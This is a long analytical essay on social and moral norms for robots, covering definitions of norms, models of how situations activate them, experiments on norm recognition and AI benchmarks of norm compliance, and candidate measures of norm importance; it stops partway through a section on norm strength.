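# Social and Moral Norms for Humans and Robots: Which Matter Most and How to Manage Their Conflicts

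## What a norm is, and why robots are said to need norms

Social and moral norms are the rules, most of them unwritten, about what people should do, may do and must not do in a given situation. When a phone rings in a library reading room, for example, its owner hurries to silence it, whispers to the caller and goes outside before speaking at a normal volume. *Teaching Robots "Manners"* (DARPA, 2017) uses this example to illustrate a limit of machines of the time, since an automatic answering system would not have adjusted to the quiet room. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had just funded a project on how people hold such norms in mind and how a machine might do the same.

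A robot that shelved books in that room would have to follow the same rules, and its designers would have to decide which norms matter most. Silence matters in a library, but surely less than calling for help when a reader collapses. The designers would also have to decide what the robot should do when norms conflict and it cannot follow them all.

### A working definition

Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, and Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, have led a long programme of research on both questions. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019), they and Paul Bello of the US Naval Research Laboratory define a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a given context. For the instruction to count as a norm, enough members of the community must in fact follow it (prevalence),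 and they must demand this of one another (normative demand).

"Action" includes mental acts, omissions and bringing about an outcome, as well as visible movements. The definition doesn't specify how many people are "enough". In an earlier chapter, *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2017) set the threshold at a majority in most cases and let it vary with the community and the kind of norm.

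Prevalence and demand usually rise together, since people tend to do what others insist on, but they are distinct. While a community is changing, people may keep demanding a practice that fewer and fewer of them follow. Sometimes nearly everyone follows a norm that nobody insists on much, because they benefit from following it.

Prevalence is also harder to measure than to define. Malle and his co-authors reported in 2019 that the eight most prevalent norms for various everyday scenes had rates from 94% down to 21%. Those figures appear to be the share of people who named a norm when they looked at a picture of the scene, not the share who follow it. *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (Malle, Austerweil and colleagues, 2021), a later paper on the same kind of task, calls this measure "community agreement", which is the better name.

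A norm belongs to a community, but to follow it a person needs a mental representation of it, which Malle and colleagues call a norm representation. They say that having one requires knowing that others follow the norm's instruction and demand that people follow it. To comply with the norm, the person must also try to follow the instruction for those reasons. A visitor who sits silently in a library because he has nobody to talk to is behaving as the norm of quiet directs, but he is not complying with it. The same is true of a robot whose maker has limited its loudspeaker to a whisper.

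Oddly, the requirement as worded also implies that someone who would never steal, whatever her neighbours did or demanded, does not comply with the norm against theft, because she keeps it for her own reasons. Some psychologists and philosophers also doubt that following a norm requires so much mental processing. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, proposes to define normativity by behaviour (compliance, enforcement and commentary) instead of by rules that the mind processes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) reports Westra and Andrews's suggestion that some norms may not be represented in any individual mind and may simply emerge from recurrent patterns of interaction. If they are right, a machine could fit into some parts of social life without representing any norms.

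People can also be wrong about which norms exist. The 2017 chapter allows for an "illusory norm," in which someone believes that the community follows and expects certain conduct when it does neither. Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Grammar of Society*, cites a case that comes close. In the early 1970s a researcher asked landlords in Oregon whether they would rent to an unmarried couple. All of them said yes, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. A landlord who turned a couple away because of that guess would have been following a norm that had very little support among landlords.

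The two versions of the definition treat such a landlord differently. The 2017 version depends on what the agent believes, so he can hold the norm even though it is illusory, and an observer can use it to predict his conduct. Under the 2019 version, which depends on what the community does, the norm does not exist. Strictly, he does not even have a norm representation, because nobody can *know* a falsehood. The community version is safer for a robot, since a machine that had picked up an illusory norm should count as mistaken.

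### Preferences, habits, values and laws

Malle and colleagues distinguish norms from widespread preferences. Taking milk in coffee is a widespread preference, because many people do it but nobody insists that others do the same. Getting in line to order the coffee is a norm, because people expect it of one another. Similarly, on a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many people queue for it, but only the queuing is guided by a norm.

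Bicchieri distinguishes habits from norms by asking whether a person would carry on if everyone else stopped. Most people, she points out, brush their teeth in the morning and would do so whether or not others did. But she would not ask for a salary in proportion to her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority. Malle and his co-authors ask instead whether others demand the behaviour. The two tests can give different answers. Parents demand that their children brush their teeth, and those children may grow up to brush regardless of what anyone else does.

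Values such as fairness, freedom and dignity apply to more kinds of actions in more contexts than norms do. A norm ties a particular action to a particular context. At a coffee counter, for example, a customer who wants to be fair still needs a norm such as "join the end of the line" to know what to do.

Laws and norms overlap, and both are public and shared, but laws also carry formal penalties. A community can write a norm into law, such as which side of the road to drive on, or leave it uncodified, such as how near to stand to someone in conversation. A law can also exist without a matching norm. Bicchieri imagines a country where bribing officials is illegal but common and tolerated. By the 2019 definition, that country has a law against bribery but no norm against it, even if many citizens privately condemn it. A robot that learned norms from the country's laws would wrongly conclude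 that there is a norm against bribery, although one might prefer that the robot keep this mistaken belief.

### Expectations and sanctions

Bicchieri's account is the main philosophical alternative. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) summarizes it, people follow a social norm because they prefer to conform. They have this preference only if they believe both that others will conform (an empirical expectation) and that others think people ought to conform (a normative expectation). Social norms in this sense often run against narrow self-interest, as when they require people to share or reciprocate. This separates them from conventions such as signalling systems, where each person mostly wants to do what the others are doing.

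The empirical and normative expectations correspond closely to prevalence and demand, but they are beliefs about the community, whereas Malle and his co-authors use facts about it. This difference matters in a case that Bicchieri takes from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull. The Ik, a starving people of hunter-gatherers, had norms of reciprocity and went to great lengths to avoid having to honour them. They mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and claim a favour later, and they hunted alone so that they would not meet anyone they had to share with. Because they avoided these situations, hardly anyone followed the norms, but nobody broke them either. On Bicchieri's account the norms plainly existed, because the expectations did. On the 2019 definition the answer is less clear, because prevalence is the share of people who follow the instruction in context C,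 and the Ik tried to prevent C from arising.

Lawless, in *Social Norms and Social Practices*, objects that Bicchieri's approach builds norms out of individuals' attitudes and preferences, and so treats the attitudes as more basic than the norms. Bicchieri offers her account as a rational reconstruction that yields testable predictions, and does not claim that people deliberate this way. Malle and Scheutz, by contrast, need a definition that describes what is in a person's mind, so that they can build a counterpart in a machine.

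Neither account makes punishment part of what a norm is, though some theorists have, and the two are closely linked. People who break norms often face gossip, criticism or exclusion. But Malle and colleagues argue that a community might keep a norm so reliably that it never needed to sanction anyone, and the norm would still exist. Bicchieri likewise holds that social norms may go entirely unenforced. Leaving sanctions out of the definition is also practical, because people voice disapproval less often in societies where compliance is high, and a robot that recognised norms only by their penalties would miss the ones people keep best.

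### Prescriptions, prohibitions and permissions

Norms come in three types. A prescription is what one is supposed to do, a prohibition is what one must not do, and a permission is what one may do. To elicit each type, Malle and colleagues showed participants a picture of a scene and asked "What are you supposed to do here?", "What are you not allowed to do here?" or "What are you allowed to do here?"

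In the 2019 paper's scheme, each type of norm affects a robot's goals differently. A prescription gives the robot a goal, and the strength of the demand sets the goal's priority. A prohibition stops the robot from pursuing a goal if doing so would involve a prohibited step or consequence. A permission confirms a goal that the robot already has. For example, a library robot might take on the goal of returning a book to its shelf, drop a route that would mean pushing past a reader, and keep its plan to use the lift because robots are allowed to ride in it.

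Permissions fit the definition badly, because permitting an action does not instruct anyone to do it, and nobody demands that others use their permissions. The 2021 paper describes two major types of norm, prescriptions and prohibitions, though it tests all three. Reading a permission as the absence of a prohibition, or as a demand that others not interfere, would make it fit, but the definition includes neither reading.

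### Social norms and moral norms

None of this separates social norms from moral ones. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science draws the usual contrast, putting justice, well-being and rights on the moral side and listing traffic, rituals and games as matters of arbitrary convention. Real cases, though, can involve both convention and morality. The side of the road a country drives on is arbitrary, but a driver who ignores the local choice may kill someone. Cutting into a queue is bad manners and also unfair to everyone in it.

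Theorists disagree about what separates social norms from moral ones, and about how best to sort norms into kinds. Bicchieri distinguishes them by people's reasons for conforming. Conforming to a social norm depends on what one expects of others, while conforming to a moral rule need not. The woman who would never steal is therefore a problem for the 2019 wording but not for Bicchieri's. Malle and Robbins (2025), in *Modern Moral Psychology*, tie morality more closely to the community, holding that it exists only against the background of a community's standards and that moral decisions are highly sensitive to what the community thinks and does. Malle and Scheutz accordingly use one definition for both kinds. That suits a robot builder, who has to deal with both the queue and the road, but it leaves open whether moral norms should count for more when a robot has to choose between norms. Experiments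 on the distinction between social and moral norms bear on how to rank norms by importance.

### Where the research came from

In 2014 the US Office of Naval Research funded a large project on moral competence in robots. Scheutz led it, and his human-robot interaction lab at Tufts lists Brown, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Georgetown and Yale as the partner universities. In an interview that Brown published that year, Malle said a morally competent robot would know its community's norms and act in light of them, recognise when others broke them, and have the vocabulary to justify itself or apologise. He gave examples of the decisions such a robot might face. A rescue robot hears two faint voices under earthquake rubble, one from a child and one from an elderly person, and has to choose which to follow. A cancer patient pleads with a medical robot for extra morphine while the doctor who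 would have to approve it is out of reach.

Norms soon became the foundation of the project. In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, Malle and Scheutz (2015) called a system of norms necessary for moral competence because people judge decisions and conduct by norms. At the International Conference on Robot Ethics the same year, Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil presented their chapter on norm networks, in which a situation activates connected bundles of norms. The chapter was published in 2017, with support from the navy and DARPA.

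In May 2017 DARPA announced the results of its own project, in which researchers at Brown and Tufts, led by Malle, set out to describe norms and norm networks formally, study experimentally how the mind stores and activates them, and find algorithms that could learn them. According to DARPA, they had produced a model of human norms that programmers could code into machines, along with a learning algorithm for unfamiliar situations. This claim calls for some caution, because the programme manager, Reza Ghanadan, said in the same announcement that nobody yet knew how to build meaningful norm processing into effective computing systems, and two years later Malle, Bello and Scheutz still wrote that no solid cognitive or computational model existed. The group went on to run experiments with people and, in Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*,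 to work on teaching norms to robots.

### The case for a norm capacity, and a doubt

The 2019 paper argues that no human community can exist without norms, and that some with poor norms have died out, so a community that includes machines as partners will not succeed without norms either. As it stands, this argument does not show that the machines themselves must represent norms. Cars and lifts already share our streets and buildings without representing any, and the community directs its demands at the people who make and operate them.

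The argument that robots need norms depends on their role as partners. The 2015 chapter claims that robots serving as collaborators and social companions need a *norm capacity*, the ability to learn, represent, activate and apply norms. The best reason is that norms are too numerous and too dependent on context to write down beforehand for a machine that goes wherever people go. Another reason is explanation. A robot that has only learned to copy human behaviour can report that an action scored best, but it cannot identify which norm it was following or notice that two norms conflict. People who work beside it will want to know both. In the 2014 interview, Malle put the case more bluntly, saying of a robot that looks after someone's ailing mother that "keeping robots amoral would simply be unethical."

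Many robots, though, are not partners in this sense. A machine that carries trays in a hospital may need only a few fixed safety rules, such as a speed limit and an order to stop when someone steps in front of it. Engineers can check these rules in advance, but not norms that a robot learns on the job. A fixed rule against giving an extra dose without a doctor's approval would settle even the morphine case, and it is far from obvious that patients or hospitals would want a machine to make an exception.

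Malle and colleagues concede part of this. They note that a robot in a limited domain, such as a nursing home or a cafeteria, would have fewer contexts to recognise, and they recommend that designers give any robot a set of built-in norms to start with. Neither their paper nor DARPA's announcement reports a test of a norm-learning robot against a rule-bound one in the same job, so the need for a full norm capacity has been argued for but not demonstrated.

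I think the disagreement comes down to how narrow a robot's job is. Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, gives the example of a voice assistant that does not know it should withhold the weather report while its owner is asleep. A quiet-hours setting would fix that, but it would not cover an afternoon nap or a guest asleep on the sofa, and it should not silence a flood warning. Each fix is easy, but a robot in a home will keep needing new ones, while a robot in a warehouse may soon have all it needs.

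A designer who gives a robot fixed rules must still decide which ones take priority when they conflict. For example, a hospital robot might have two rules: never block a corridor, and never leave a fallen patient alone. Eventually a patient will fall in a corridor, and someone must have decided beforehand which rule the robot should break.

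## How norms are linked in the mind and called up by a situation

A hospital robot can weigh its rule about corridors against its rule about fallen patients only if both are active in its planning when a patient falls. It will probably hold many other rules, about lifts, visiting hours, wet floors and how loudly to speak at night, and it cannot check them all before each step. People hold far more norms than such a robot, yet the right ones usually occur to them within a second or two.

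Psychologists who study norms often suppose that the mind contains a norm system, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a set of mechanisms dedicated to handling information about norms and producing norm-related behaviour. In *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil propose that people learn norms flexibly but store them all in one general logical format. On their account, people keep norms in an organised structure, and a context activates only the relevant part of it. People also continuously update the norms they have stored.

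The usual format for a norm is a conditional, which Malle and colleagues write as C → D(A), where C is a context, A is an action and D is one of the three types of norm. The rule against shouting in a library becomes "in a library → prohibited (shouting)". One weakness they find in this format is that C cannot plausibly be a long checklist of conditions that must all hold, because a library with half-empty shelves is still a library. An overall estimate of the probability of being in a library would work better.

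The arrow is also a problem, because in standard logic a conditional is true whenever its first part is false. For someone in a car park, "if I am in a library, I must shout" counts as true. Malle and colleagues therefore suggest writing D(A, C) instead, which states a relation between an action and a context.

### Norms as a network

Each node in the network model is an instruction to do or not do something, with a value for how strongly the community demands it. A link between two nodes represents the probability that the same context will activate both. "Be quiet" and "don't write in the books" would have a strong link, while "be quiet" and "wear sunscreen" would have a weak one or none.

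Malle and colleagues expect such a network to have a core of widely shared or important norms and a periphery of weaker ones. They also expect it to be a "small world" network, in which each node connects to only a few others and those neighbours mostly connect to one another, forming tight clusters. A few bridging nodes keep the paths between clusters short. Networks of word meanings have this shape, and Malle and colleagues predict that norm networks are even sparser and more clustered because norms are so closely tied to their contexts. A robot with a network like this could load the cluster of norms for a library and ignore nearly all the others.

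Their illustration is a network of the prescriptions people listed when they saw a picture of a library, with larger circles for the norms that more people mentioned. Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, report what people said they were *allowed* to do there. The most common answer was reading (84%), followed by studying (68%), sitting and checking out books (47% each), and using computers, learning and being quiet (32% each).

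People also tended to list the common answers early. Studying and reading had average positions of 1.8 and 2.1 in people's lists, and being quiet 7.5, whereas a random order would have put each at about 4.2. One would expect this pattern if people start from the core of a network and move outwards. However, the percentages are consistent with a group of only 19 people, so small differences between them mean little.

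Quiet is surprisingly at the edge of the library's norms, probably because the question asked about permissions, and few people think of silence as something a library lets them do. The core norms therefore depend on whether one asks what people may do, should do or must not do, and a full model of the library would have to combine all three.

### Two models of activation

According to Sarathy and colleagues, a phone ringing in a library activates at least three norms in its owner's mind: that people should answer when someone calls, that they shouldn't talk on the phone in a library, and that they may whisper briefly. Malle and his co-authors have proposed two models of how this happens.

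In one model, the agent first works out which context it is in. It collects features, such as shelves, desks and a sign at the entrance, from what it perceives and already knows, and picks the context that is most probable given those features. It then activates the norms stored for that context. Sarathy and colleagues define a unit that would suit this model, the "norm frame", which contains norms of one type with the same context conditions. The agent can then reason with a few frames instead of all its norms.

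In the other model, each feature of a situation triggers its own norms, without the agent ever deciding what kind of place it is in. The ringing phone triggers "answer it", a person reading nearby triggers "don't disturb", and someone giving a speech would trigger "don't interrupt". The agent ends up with the right set of norms because features that belong together usually occur together.

Both models have weak points. An agent that recognises contexts first will get every norm wrong if it mistakes the context, and it has no basis for choosing norms in an unfamiliar kind of place. It may also struggle when a situation belongs to two contexts, like the hospital corridor where an accident has just happened. The feature model handles such mixtures better, since the corridor triggers "keep clear" and the patient triggers "stay and help". But it has no easy way to tell that the bookshelves in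 a furniture shop do not call for silence.

Malle and colleagues also sketch a combination of the two, in which a few conspicuous objects activate a few norms. Because norms are specific to contexts, even a few make one context much more likely than the rest. The agent guesses that it is in that context and looks for features that would confirm the guess. It also predicts further norms, which it can check by watching what other people do.

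Experiments could distinguish the models by separating features from contexts. Suppose people see a picture of a library laid out for a wedding party. If they recognise the context first, only wedding norms should come to mind, but if features activate norms directly, the shelves should still prompt some people to lower their voices. Experiments could also measure how quickly norms come to mind. Blurring the whole picture should delay all the norms about equally if people must recognise the context first, while on the feature model, covering the desks should slow only the norms associated with desks. Malle and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the sight of a library activates the norm of quiet, but that fits both models because a picture of a library supplies both the context and its features.

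### What people list and what they recognise

The 2021 experiments by Malle and colleagues measured how closely norms are tied to particular contexts and how quickly a picture activates them, but did not test the two models against each other. For the first study, the researchers chose eight public scenes: a vegetable harvest, a jogging path, a restaurant, a public restroom, a cave, a beach, a boardroom and a library. Participants each saw four. A sentence gave them a role, such as farm worker, and they then had 60 seconds to type as many norms as they could. One group listed prescriptions, another permissions and a third prohibitions. Two coders grouped answers that meant the same thing, so "be quiet" and "don't talk" counted as one norm.

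The 119 people in the analysis listed an average of 6.4 prescriptions, 7.0 permissions and 5.0 prohibitions per scene. They also agreed less about prohibitions. On average, 37% of participants named each top-ten prescription, while 27% named each top-ten prohibition. The largest difference was in how specific the norms were to a scene. Of the 80 top-ten prescriptions (ten for each scene), 87.5% appeared in only one scene, compared with 82.5% of the permissions and 48.8% of the prohibitions.

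A larger replication with 120 people per norm type found the same three differences. It used "forbidden" instead of "not allowed", because the "not" might have slowed people down. The researchers also asked other participants what came to mind when they saw each picture. For the restaurant, only one of the ten most common prescriptions matched any of the ten most common associations, so people were not just naming whatever the picture made them think of.

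The 87.5% should be treated with some caution because the eight scenes were very different. Eight restaurants would surely share many more norms. The task also captures only norms that people can put into words. Most people keep a certain distance from a stranger in conversation, but few would think to type that norm.

In the second study, participants saw a scene and judged 14 actions one at a time, answering "yes" or "no" to a question such as "Are you supposed to do this here?" Seven of the actions were local, meaning that people in the first study had often listed them for that scene. The other seven came from the lists for other scenes. The researchers recruited 360 people and excluded a few dozen for incomplete or unusable data.

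| | Prescriptions | Permissions | Prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to local actions | 95% | 98% | 83% |
| "Yes" to actions from other scenes | 51% | 65% | 68% |
| Time to say "yes", local actions | 1,087 ms | 1,095 ms | 1,522 ms |
| Time to say "yes", actions from other scenes | 1,330 ms | 1,318 ms | 1,374 ms |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.44 | 1.49 | 0.50 |

The last row gives a measure from signal detection theory. It compares how often people say "yes" to local actions and to the others, correcting for a general tendency to say "yes". A score of 0 means that people do not tell the two apart at all. The figure for permissions comes from Sarathy and colleagues' early analysis of what appears to be the same experiment.

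People accepted local prescriptions and permissions about a quarter of a second faster than imported ones. Malle and colleagues infer that the picture had already activated those norms before the question appeared. People were slower, however, to accept local prohibitions than imported ones. The researchers could not readily explain this reversal, and reported that an ongoing replication with new scenes showed equal times instead. People took an average of 1,443 ms to reject prescriptions, compared with 1,779 ms for prohibitions and 1,715 ms for permissions. Rejecting permissions may be slow because denying that something is permitted amounts to calling it prohibited.

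Prescriptions came to mind more quickly than prohibitions, even though psychologists have often found that bad things grab attention more than good ones do, which suggests the reverse. Malle and colleagues explain this result by what each type of norm is for. It helps to have prescriptions ready on entering a place, but it would waste effort to activate dozens of prohibitions against actions that nobody was considering. For example, because some beaches allow nudity, others need an explicit rule against it, but no beach needs a rule against murder. On this account, people look up a prohibition when they consider the action it forbids.

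This explanation is plausible, but typicality could also explain the response times. People often read in libraries and seldom yell in them, so they may process "reading" quickly when they see a picture of a library simply because it is typical of the place. Most prescribed and permitted actions are typical of their settings, while most prohibited actions are not. The free-association test counts against this explanation for the listing task, but the researchers did not report a similar check on the response times.

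The low discrimination score for prohibitions is also ambiguous. Malle and colleagues take it to show that people have difficulty telling local prohibitions from others. But the score counts every "yes" to an imported prohibition as a mistake, and a rule that people listed for the beach, such as one against littering, may also apply in the boardroom. Answers to local prohibitions are better evidence of difficulty, because "yes" was the expected answer there, and people gave it 83% of the time, against 95% for prescriptions. Malle and colleagues grant that dangerous places, which their scenes did not include, might bring more prohibitions to mind.

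The difference between prescriptions and prohibitions suggests a way to save computation in robots. Malle and colleagues warned in 2019 that checking every possible plan against every norm could lead to a computational explosion. They suggested guiding the robot mainly by the prescriptions for its context and having it ask for clarification when a goal matches none of them. A designer could also have the robot check the relevant prohibitions whenever it considers a particular action. Robots would need this check more than people do. People can leave most prohibitions dormant because most forbidden actions never occur to them, but a program planning the shortest route to a shelf may well find one that goes over a reading table.

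Neither experiment shows that norms form a network. Malle and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of how norm representations are organised, apart from a modest correlation (r = −.26) between how many people listed a norm and how early they listed it. Every participant was looking at a picture, which could have activated each norm separately, and Malle and colleagues leave open whether norms are linked in memory at all. One could test this by mentioning a norm without showing a scene and measuring whether people then recognise a related norm faster.

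The results also do not fit well with the idea of a small-world network. Only five of the top prescriptions appeared in more than one scene, each in exactly two. Connecting eight clusters takes at least seven such links, so these five alone would leave the network in at least three separate pieces. Norms further down the lists quite likely supply the missing links, since participants accepted about half of the imported prescriptions when asked directly.

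Ordinary word associations would be a poor substitute for links between norms. "Table" and "chair" are closely associated in memory, but, as Malle and colleagues point out, people are supposed to eat at the table and sit on the chair, not the reverse.

### Linked beliefs and scripts

Sparkman and Weber (2023), in *Beyond the single norm*, provide stronger evidence of links, from a different kind of network. In three studies with 3,872 people in total, they examined what Americans in the north-eastern coastal states believe about one another's views on offshore wind power. In the first study, 1,000 people estimated how many others in the region held each of 50 opinions, for example that offshore wind is a good source of energy or that nuclear plants are risky. The links in this network are correlations between these estimates, so two opinions have a strong link if people who think the first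 is common also tend to think the second is common (or, for a negative correlation, rare).

Most of the links were weak, with a median strength of 0.196 on a scale from 0 to 1, but links between opinions on similar subjects were stronger. All 50 estimates together predicted people's own attitudes better than any single estimate did. For example, what people thought others believed about a law mandating offshore wind accounted for about 21% of the variation in their own support for such a law, while all 50 accounted for about 42%. In the second study, different participants sorted the statements by topic and judged which were broader. The first sample had tended to rate statements in the same group as similarly common.

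The third study was an experiment with 2,474 people. Sparkman and Weber told some of them a true poll result, for instance that 85% of people in the region considered offshore wind a good source of energy. Those participants raised their estimates of how common that opinion was and, to a lesser extent, their estimates for other opinions. The more strongly an opinion had correlated with the one in the poll, the more its estimate rose. The differences were small. On a seven-point scale, the modeled estimates were 4.04 for opinions with no correlation and 4.24 for those with a correlation of 0.60. Estimates also shifted slightly for opinions connected to the poll only through a third opinion, but the statistical evidence for this was weak (p = .043). Broad opinions did not influence narrow ones more than narrow ones influenced broad ones.

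These links connect beliefs about prevalence, whereas the links in the model of Malle and colleagues represent the chance that one context activates two norms together. For example, someone who thinks that most people queue politely may also think that most people tip well, though few situations call for both. Many of the 50 items, such as "nuclear power plants are a risky technology", are not norms in the sense used here because they don't prescribe any action. The experiment does support a version of continuous updating, in which learning that one view is common changes people's estimates of related views. A robot that revised its estimates in this way could learn faster, but an error in one estimate would also spread to related ones.

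In *Shrieking Sirens*, Bicchieri and McNally (2018) argue that particular schemata trigger social norms and that scripts ground those norms. A schema is a person's general knowledge about a kind of thing, such as what a library is and who works there. A script is a schema for a sequence of events, such as ordering, eating and paying in a restaurant. Schemata form a network, and Bicchieri and McNally hold that norms do too, so that activation can spread from one to another.

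Scripts represent the sequence in which norms apply, which a network of co-activated norms does not. A restaurant activates both "order from the menu" and "pay the bill", but a robot that tried to pay before ordering would be following the right norms in the wrong sequence. Similarly, the owner of the ringing phone should leave the room before talking normally. A link that records only how often two norms are active together cannot represent this sequence, so a robot would need something like scripts in addition to its network.

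### Whether current models apply norms that nobody mentions

Both models of activation require an agent that can interpret a scene. In 2019, Malle and colleagues thought that programs had become good at classifying objects but were far from recognising the relations that define a context, such as this person, in this role, performing this action in this space. Since then, developers have built AI models that process images and text and can plan a robot's actions, and researchers have begun to test whether these models recognise the norms of a scene.

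*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on first-person video of everyday activities. The models were strong at visual recognition and abstract reasoning but understood the norms of physical situations less well than people did. Their errors came mainly from misjudging which norms were sensible in the scene and which should take priority. Giving the models relevant material from stored examples improved their answers, even on kinds of video outside the original set. The test did not include sound, which is a significant gap because many norms concern noise.

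A model that can answer a question about a norm may still fail to follow it while doing another task. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks such as crossing a road, waiting in a queue or fetching an object that belongs to someone. In every scene, the model received an ordinary goal, a first-person view and a list of possible actions. It could reach the goal by either following or breaking a relevant norm, which the instruction never mentioned. For example, two routes might lead to a destination across the road, only one of them by the crosswalk. Zhao and colleagues scored only the planned actions, not any explanation that came with them.

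They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. Overall, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%, and they did both in 20.3%. They never washed used dishes or returned shared objects. They avoided private rooms in only 0.7% of trials, which is harder to excuse than leaving dishes unwashed, since a person given the same bare instruction in a simulation might not always wash up either.

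Zhao and colleagues then repeated the scenes with hints. Naming a broad category, such as traffic rules, raised compliance from 24.7% to 43.9%. Stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8%, and to 71.3% for private rooms. So the models could often follow a norm that they did not apply without a hint. In Malle and colleagues' terms, this is mainly a failure of activation.

To find out which kind of help matters most, the researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro three more hints. The first was a person's description of the objects and spatial relations that mattered for the task, and it mentioned no norms. The second was a set of five general norms that a search program had retrieved from NormBank, a collection of about 150,000 entries. For the third, they trained a small model to look at the picture and write a hint.

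| Hint given to Gemini 3 Pro | Followed the norm | Followed the norm and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Broad category of norm | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| The exact rule | 70.4% | 59.6% |
| Description of the relevant parts of the scene | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Five norms retrieved from NormBank | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Hint written by the small model | 50.2% | 46.0% |

The description of the scene helped almost as much as the rule itself, while the retrieved norms hardly helped at all. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models mainly struggle to spot which visible facts have normative significance, and that a lack of general knowledge about norms matters less. This seems right, but whoever wrote the descriptions had already picked out the relevant parts of each scene for the models, and picking them out is a large part of what activation is supposed to do.

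The failure of retrieval is harder to interpret because nobody checked whether the five retrieved norms suited the scene. If they did not, the search program also failed to activate the right norms. Retrieval did help in *EgoNormia*, but that paper tested how well models understood norms, so the models were already attending to them.

These findings make the pessimism of 2019 partly outdated. When Zhao and colleagues classified the failures in NormAct without hints, the most common kind was failing to identify the norm that applied, rather than misperceiving the scene. It occurred in 47.3% of all trials. Still, the scenes were synthetic, the tasks were short, the actions were high-level, and each scene tested one norm that its designers had chosen in advance. A real library or hospital ward would activate many norms at once, and newer models may score differently from these three.

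As the hints became more explicit, failures to identify the norm fell to 12.5% of trials, but the models more often sacrificed either the goal or the norm to satisfy the other. They did this in 6.8% of trials without a hint and in 21.9% when they had the exact rule. They never had to choose, because Zhao and colleagues had verified that every scene contained at least one sequence of actions that satisfied both.

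## Which norms matter most

When a patient falls in a hospital corridor, a nurse can easily rank the norms that come to mind. Staying with the patient matters more than keeping the corridor clear, and both matter more than speaking softly. A robot that had activated the same norms would need a measure of their criticality, meaning how much it matters that people keep one norm rather than another. There are several possible measures, and a designer who picked the wrong one could build a polite robot that puts minor norms ahead of important ones.

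### Five candidate measures

The most obvious way to measure a norm's importance is normative demand, or how strongly the community insists on the norm. A designer could instead use prevalence, on the theory that people follow the norms they care about, or centrality, meaning how well connected a norm is in the norm network. The remaining options are the severity of the harm when someone breaks the norm and the norm's breadth, or the number of contexts in which it applies.

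The four examples in the table show how differently these measures rank norms. The entries are rough estimates, not data. Centrality here means how many people would mention the norm when they see a typical setting, because Malle and colleagues used mentions to set the size of the circles in their library network.

| Norm | Demand | Prevalence | Mentions | Harm if broken | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
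| Do not kill | Very strong | Nearly total | Hardly any (on a beach) | Extreme | Nearly everywhere |
| Clean your hands before touching a patient | Strong | Patchy | Many (on a ward) | Sometimes fatal | Narrow |
| Keep your voice down in a library | Moderate | High | Many | Slight | Narrow |
| Thank someone who helps you | Mild | High | Few | Slight | Very wide |

The number of times people mention a norm reflects how readily a place brings it to mind, so it is a poor measure of how much the norm matters. If researchers showed people a picture of a beach and asked what they must not do there, many would probably mention littering and hardly anyone would mention killing, but nobody would conclude that littering is worse. The 2021 experiments on activation suggested that people seldom think of a prohibition until someone considers the forbidden act.

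Centrality has the same problem, because a norm that seldom comes to mind is seldom active together with other norms, so its links to them are weak. Malle and colleagues expected important norms to be at the core of a network, but the beach example suggests that an important norm can lie far outside the core. A robot that saved memory by loading only the core norms for the beach would leave out the rule against killing.

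Prevalence is a better proxy for demand, at least for everyday behaviour. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) asked people around the world to rate 150 combinations of a behaviour and a situation, such as singing on a bus. The combinations that people thought were more common also tended to be the ones they thought were more appropriate, with a correlation of 0.84. But some of that correlation may come from people inferring that common behaviour is acceptable. Prevalence is also least reliable where following a norm takes effort, as when busy hospital staff have to wash their hands.

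Severity of harm seems closer to what people mean by importance, but the harm varies between violations. Most unwashed hands infect nobody, so a designer would have to estimate either the average harm or the worst case, and the two can rank norms in opposite orders. Some norms that people care deeply about, such as treating a corpse with respect, also protect something other than anyone's health or comfort.

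Malle and colleagues suggest that, as a first approximation, demand is a linear function of prevalence and other factors such as the severity of the consequences. One could write this as demand = *a* × prevalence + *b* × severity + other terms, with *a* and *b* estimated from data. Taken literally, the formula gives every common practice some demand, even if skipping it harms nobody. But putting milk in coffee, their own example, is common and carries no demand, so the formula can at best apply to practices that are already norms.

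Even so, demand is the most promising of the five, because a community can consider harm, custom and anything else it cares about when it decides how strongly to insist on a norm. Demand is harder to measure, though. Malle and colleagues would have a robot estimate it from how consistently people comply, how forcefully they urge and warn one another, and how severely they punish violations. But using compliance as evidence makes the estimate depend partly on prevalence, so the robot would underrate the handwashing norm for the same reason.

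### Measuring strength through words

Malle, in *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* (2020), looked for a measure of norm strength in language. People who teach norms rarely give numbers, but they do choose between words such as "frowned upon" and "forbidden". If people represent norms in degrees, he reasoned, they should agree on how strong such words are, whereas they would have no reason to agree if the words were merely synonyms. Asking people how bad various violations were would have made it hard to isolate the strength of the norm, because those judgements also depend on the harm done and the violator's intentions.

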